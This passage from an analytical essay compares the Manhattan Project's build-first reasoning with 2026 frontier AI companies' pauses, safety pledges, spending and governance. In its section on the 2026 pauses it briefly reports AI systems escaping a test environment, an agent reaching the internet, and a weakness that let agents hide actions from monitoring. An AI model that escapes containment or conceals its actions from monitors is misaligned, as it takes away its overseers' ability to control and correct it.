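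Withdrawing labour also has less effect as a project nears completion, as Sutskever and Brockman argued about OpenAI in 2017. By July 1945 the bombs existed, so the signers in Chicago had little work left to withhold. They would have had more influence a year earlier, when their fear of Germany was still reasonable.

A programme can end quickly when the person in charge wants it to. Belfield contrasts the bomb with Nixon's decision in 1969 to give up American biological weapons. He explains that the Soviet programme, unlike the American one, had a large military and industrial lobby that depended on its growth. Altman and Amodei are closer to Nixon's position than to Szilard's, since each can order his company to stop training a model. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also write that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time.

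### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its competitors did. The policy made one exception, for an extreme emergency, which rested on a build-first argument. If a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it, the company might loosen its restrictions.

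Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made competition an ordinary reason to continue. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. In place of the old promise, it committed to publishing plans for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

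Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its competitors are less careful and would not slow down too. But the change removes the promise in a close race, where it was most needed because a company is then most tempted to let its safeguards fall behind. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a significant lead means more than that, Anthropic will rarely meet the condition for pausing.

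A report summarised by Fudan University applies the same reasoning to a general pause. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and let others verify that they had. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, dismisses a June 2026 Anthropic pledge with such a condition as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

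### The pauses of 2026

The companies nevertheless stopped several times in 2026 without waiting for anyone. OpenAI paused some frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

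OpenAI stopped again after an agent reached the internet in September, pausing frontier model training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI told the public three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had earlier found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

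Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive, since OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October. But the company kept the programme going and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after news of the decision came out.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model, the first stage of the model's training, in January instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic first wanted better security for the model and better alignment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research runs continued, which makes up for some of the lost time. Amodei said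 he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for safety work during that time.

The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. It still believes that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept selling new models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which it released ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November.

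Anthropic's shares rose on the day the delay was announced, but an important stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of a pause. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, and had warned buyers in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A longer pause would help show how many of them had accepted that risk.

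### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for preparations that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi recounts how readers argued about when a slowdown would be necessary and whether even preparing for one was wise. The argument became more heated after the attack on Hugging Face. Like Szilard, the employees were asking other people to decide. But his petition stayed secret until after the war, and they had the advantage that no general could suppress their letter.

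Amodei used the same phrase in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed within hours and promised to match that step, and Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours.

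The companies had not agreed to slow down. Huamani and Chan cite competition at home and from China, the profits at stake, and Trump's opposition as obstacles. A joint slowdown might also be illegal, because a court may treat competitors that agree to limit what they produce as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it was voluntary.

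In the second part of his essay, Amodei asked Congress to require restraint by law. He proposed independent audits, government power to block dangerous training runs or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence the same day. They wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control, but did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

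Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that eleven weeks after the September essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to follow rules that would ruin small ones. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also rejected a slowdown, but he has a financial interest in the question, since fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

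thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different objection. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company sets an example of responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. thezvi replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to do this, which encourages others to race there too, and that it could set the same example from second place. If so, Anthropic could slow down considerably without losing what it says it builds for.

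### People who left

Employees of AI companies can resign much more openly than Rotblat could. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by rushing towards self-improving superintelligence. Within days, the industry leaders called for a slowdown. Coxon may have added to the pressure on them, but Amodei could hardly have conceived his long essay in response.

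OpenAI once tried to limit what departing staff could say by asking them to sign agreements not to criticise it. Fear of losing their shares had some of the same effect as the order Rotblat's security officer gave him. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. When reporters revealed the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped them and let former employees keep their shares.

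Many people who leave an AI company over safety go on to build AI elsewhere, and a resignation slows the industry only if the industry loses the person's skills. Jan Leike, who led an alignment team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 because he thought the company was putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Amodei himself had left OpenAI to start a competitor. Rotblat moved to medical physics, but by Brown's account even he continued for some years to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

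Employees can also oppose further work by staying. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. These employees have more power than the signers in Chicago did in July 1945, because the systems they fear most do not exist yet. It is unknown whether they would leave together.

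### Which stops depend on rivals

The table sorts the promises and pauses by whether a developer's decision depends on its competitors.

| Promise or pause | Depends on rivals? | Duration or status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | No, except in an extreme emergency | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Yes, it needs a significant lead | In force |
| Anthropic's June 2026 pledge | Yes, every rival must do the same | Never triggered |
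| OpenAI's August pause | No | Two weeks for some training |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Successor released about seven weeks later |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | No | In force as an experiment |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | Yes, the law would bind every frontier company | Not enacted |

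The companies have been willing to pause alone for days or weeks, but they want their rivals to be bound to pause too before they accept anything longer. This is understandable in a close race. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week pause uses up half its lead, and a six-month pause would put it three months behind.

All the actual pauses were also responses to danger in the companies' own work. In terms of the earlier test, the developers had found that r, the risk their project added, was higher than they thought. In 1944 the scientists learned instead that q₀, the rival's chance of being first, had collapsed. No AI company has yet stopped because a rival became less likely to be first, and none has said publicly what evidence about Google or China would convince it that it no longer needed to build.

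Such evidence might not be enough anyway. When Germany dropped out, the American government still wanted to defeat Japan and impress the Soviet Union. If an AI company's feared rival dropped out, the company would still have other competitors, customers and shareholders. The sixth premise is therefore true of brief interruptions, but neither the bomb project nor the AI companies have shown that they could give up the technology once the original reason for building it was gone. So the earlier test should use the higher value of r, which includes the dangers of continuing.

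## A wartime state project and private companies

The American government paid for the whole Manhattan Project, was the only customer for the bomb, and was fighting a war that would one day end. A frontier AI company sells its models to the public, competes with other companies, and has investors who expect a profit. Some of these differences strengthen the build-first argument, but more weaken it.

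### What the two efforts cost

Early in his study, Ord puts the bomb project's peak share of American GDP at about 0.05 percent, but later in it he gives 0.4 percent. Belfield uses the higher figure, which also appears in the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison of government research programmes, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

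The higher figure is right. Ord puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, with 51 percent of that, about $930 million, spent in 1944. American GDP that year was $224.4 billion, according to Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost*, so the project's share was 0.42 percent. At 0.05 percent, the project would have spent only $112 million in all of 1944, its peak year, but Gosling reports that it was spending $100 million a month by the middle of that year. Ord may have divided one month's spending by a whole year's GDP, which would give a result close to his lower figure.

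The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year for spending. That is probably a mistake, since the plants were finished by then and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the highest spending in 1944.

For 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft told investors in October about their capital spending, which goes largely on data centres and chips. The last column of the table assumes an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

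| | Manhattan Project, 1944 | Four technology companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the year | $0.93 billion | $720–740 billion |
| American GDP | $224 billion | About $32 trillion |
| Spending as a share of GDP | 0.42 percent | About 2.3 percent |

The four companies are therefore spending more than five times the bomb project's peak share. Meta alone, which plans to spend the least of the four at $135–145 billion, roughly matches that share. The comparison is rough because some of the money goes abroad or into warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and because it leaves out other large spenders such as Oracle and SpaceX.

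Ord calculates that the bomb cost as much as nine days of the American war effort, so the government could have abandoned it without much effect on the economy. The Manhattan Project was the only project of its size, and without American money there would have been no bomb in 1945. Several AI companies can each afford an effort on that scale. This strengthens the first premise, that the technology will come anyway, but weakens any one company's claim that its participation decides who is first.

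### Profit as another reason to build

Private companies did much of the work on the bomb, but they did not expect large profits from it. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. AI developers and their investors, by contrast, stand to gain enormously from being first.

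A company that feared a reckless rival would build quickly, but so would one that only wanted customers, so speed doesn't show whether a company is acting on the build-first argument or seeking profit. The two motives lead to different behaviour when caution costs money. OpenAI gave up a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that it cared about more than revenue. But releasing a model that went beyond what its users had authorised might also have lost it customers, so the company's motive isn't clear in this case either.

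The profit motive makes AI companies less reliable judges of a rival's chances and of the danger in their own work. A company that overestimates its rival and underestimates the danger can keep selling its products. It would also bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, while its owners would keep most of the profit from avoiding a pause. Szilard wanted research money too, but he did not stand to make a fortune by exaggerating the German threat. The companies' incentives do not make the argument false, because whether a Chinese laboratory would be first if the American ones stopped does not depend on who owns shares in Anthropic.

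The historian Adam Tooze thinks this is the main difference between the two cases. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) summarises his Financial Times column, which argued that "political economy" separates the AI race from the Manhattan Project. He agrees with a colleague that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. If he is right, the sixth premise is weaker for AI than it was for the bomb, because stopping would hurt millions of people who had no part in the decision to build.

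The companies' accounts partly support him. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Some are raising money to cover the difference, and they will need something to run in the data centres they build with it. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

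But investors also worry about how much companies are spending. The large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published these results, partly because of their heavy spending. In a November survey by Bank of America, only 16 percent of fund managers wanted companies to increase their capital spending. Shareholders might therefore welcome a slower build-out, as long as customers kept paying for existing models. A halt that made people doubt AI would ever be profitable would be much more dangerous to the markets, and Tooze's warning applies best to that kind of halt.

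In his Financial Times column, Tooze acknowledges that the nuclear arms race also involved commercial interests. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. This lobby formed after the government had built the bomb, whereas AI began in the private sector and had commercial backers from the start.

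### A weapon and a product for everyone

The Manhattan Project had one goal, and its customer, the government, could tell when that goal had been reached. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with federal energy research, which has several conflicting goals and succeeds only if private buyers want the results. Frontier AI is much more like energy research in this respect. Japan's surrender fulfilled the bomb project's mission, although the United States went on assembling weapons. OpenAI announced an "AGI era" in September 2026 and released another model in November. Without an agreed end point, a developer can always say that the race is still on, which makes the sixth premise harder to satisfy.

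A state that stopped halfway to a bomb would also have had nothing to show for its spending. Ord compares funding a bomb to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays whether or not it wins. Governments did not know how much a bomb would cost or whether it would work. AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, can sell each model on the way to AGI, which lets them continue for years without knowing whether they will get there. This makes it more likely that somebody will build AGI, which gives some support to the first two premises.

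Selling models weakens the fourth premise, that building keeps the danger away. The United States never offered atomic bombs to the public, but AI companies release their systems to millions of people, including some of the criminals and hostile governments that a careful developer hopes to protect everyone else from. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, points out that the harm from AI can come later, when people misuse a model at scale. She quotes a recent Foreign Affairs article, according to which nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to such a release.

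Companies can limit this danger by selling their riskiest models only to approved customers, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. They can also change or withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

Selling models publicly also has advantages. Thousands of outsiders test each new model and report its faults, whereas the physicists had to check in secret whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Anyone can also see roughly how good a competitor's released models are, so an AI company has less excuse than Groves had for misjudging its rival. However, the models that companies keep for internal use remain hidden, and those may matter most.

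A useful product also changes the earlier test, which compared only dangers. If B is the benefit to the people who use the technology, building passes when:

**(q₀ − q₁)H + B > rL**

In the illustrative figures for late 1944, building removed 0.5 units of danger and added five, so it failed the test. With a benefit of five it would pass, since 5.5 is greater than five, but almost all of that 5.5 would come from the benefit and only 0.5 from countering the rival. A developer who relies on new medicines and cheaper software is making an ordinary case for a risky technology. Most of those benefits would still arrive if the industry moved more slowly, so only the benefits lost through delay are a reason to hurry.

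### Who is in charge

*Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Mint, treats government control as the decisive difference. It argues that the federal government started the bomb project, oversaw it, understood the science, and afterwards controlled nuclear technology at home. Unlike any company, a government can negotiate with a rival, threaten retaliation, and send agents to find out what the rival is building, all of which matter for the build-first argument.

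The piece makes the wartime government look more competent than it was. Refugee scientists and British researchers had to push officials into taking the bomb seriously, and very few officials understood the project even at its height. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding, though according to Groves they knew nothing about what it was for. Harry Truman, who would decide whether to use the bomb, received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

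Gibbons compares company heads with the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Altman and Amodei can each decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the nuclear comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. The same concern bears on the third premise, because an American company may be preferable to the Chinese government as the first owner of AGI, but its chief executive is also unelected.

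In 1942 the United States was also at war with Germany, so it could not have made an agreement, and it had good reason to think that Hitler would use any weapon he had. The United States and China are at peace, trade with each other and have begun to discuss AI. The harm from a Chinese lead is therefore less immediate, and there is time to try an agreement first, so the case for building is weaker than it was in 1942. The bomb project's scientists also knew that their original reason for building the bomb would end when Germany surrendered, whereas competition with China has no comparable end point.

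### Where the critics disagree

These critics all reject the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, but for partly incompatible reasons. The Mint piece favorably contrasts the state's control of nuclear technology with the lack of such control over AI. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of the article in the American journal of that name, warns that the comparison overstates the success of nuclear governance, which is still disputed. It also lists practical obstacles to governing AI the same way. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than the components of AI, and private companies are developing AI faster than governments can regulate it. Politicians also have had no equivalent of Hiroshima they can use to persuade the public that the danger is real.

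Gibbons wants to give the American government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. Tooze is more worried about how the comparison shapes people's expectations. The analogy is implicitly reassuring because everyone knows that the nuclear arms race has not so far led to nuclear war. He also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the hydrogen bomb created a danger on that scale only in the 1950s. If he is right, the founders of AI companies face a larger L, the harm of a catastrophe from their own project, than Szilard had reason to expect in 1939. That is a strong reason not to build first unless H, the harm from a rival's success, has grown as much.

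In an older objection, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for policy to rest on the analogy. This is a good reason not to treat every advanced chip like enriched uranium, but it is less convincing about superintelligence, because a technology can have thousands of harmless uses and still be catastrophic in its most powerful form.

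### How the comparison can still help

Ord anticipated several of these objections in 2022. He noted that the world was not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies were not weapons, and that companies might replace national programmes. He hoped there would be no arms race this time, a hope that now looks optimistic. He still recommended studying the bomb, as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

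Ord's best reason is that five great powers tried to build an atomic bomb at the same time, so historians can see which obstacles stopped each of them. For example, Britain and Germany both mismeasured graphite, but Britain had an ally to correct the mistake. Ord also separates steps that needed insight from those that needed "grind", his term for steady progress through money and labour. About two thirds of the American budget went on building plants, and only eight percent on scientific work. AI companies likewise spend vast sums on chips and buildings while competing for a small number of researchers. In both cases, the few people with the necessary expertise may have more power over the project than their salaries suggest.

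Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) similarly concludes that scientists have considerable influence and a corresponding responsibility. This is optimistic about the Manhattan Project's scientists, given what happened to Szilard's petition, but it may be truer of AI researchers, who can publish their objections and change employers.

A comparison can also warn without supplying a plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that some authors use the Baruch Plan's failure to argue against agreements that would lock in one side's lead. Others use the spying at Los Alamos to argue against delaying safety work in the belief that secrets will stay secret. Both lessons concern the behaviour of governments and spies, so they don't require AI to resemble a bomb.

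*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the analogy partly on the grounds that people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. This makes it easier to explain a danger quickly, but readers who know the Manhattan Project's history may also assume that there is a rival to beat, as there was with Germany.

### Whether a government project would restore the analogy

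A government could remove some of these differences by taking over the development of AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make such a project safer, without saying whether it should exist. She suggests the US president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' output for national defence. By claiming most of the available computing power, the government could in effect stop anyone else from training frontier models, even without nationalising the companies. Whether the law would allow this is disputed.

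Such a project would go well beyond the 2024 commission's proposal, which would let the companies keep what they had built, and the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. It would most strengthen the fifth premise, that building adds less danger than it removes. American companies would no longer race one another, so the project could use its lead over China to work on safety. It would also strengthen the fourth premise, because without government help, private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

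Some of this gain could disappear. A visible national project might convince China that it had to start its own or sabotage the American one, as *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts. Secrecy would also shut out the users and independent researchers who now find faults in released models. The project would give a few officials control of AGI, so the third premise would depend on who is in government.

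The sixth premise would change least. A government project would have no shareholders to satisfy, but neither did the Manhattan Project, and it continued after Germany was beaten. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards that the Manhattan Project lacked. Project leaders would have to be willing to give up on reaching AGI quickly if they found they could not do it safely. Development would halt at set levels of risk, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. Staff who disagreed could use a protected channel that had to resolve their complaint, so a project leader could not hold a petition until it no longer mattered, as Groves did.

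These rules would have given Rotblat and Szilard far more influence than they had on the bomb project. But they deal mainly with danger inside the project, so a president who wanted AGI for other reasons could still continue after the rival had dropped out. To prevent that, the law creating the project would also have to specify what evidence about China would end it and who would judge that evidence.
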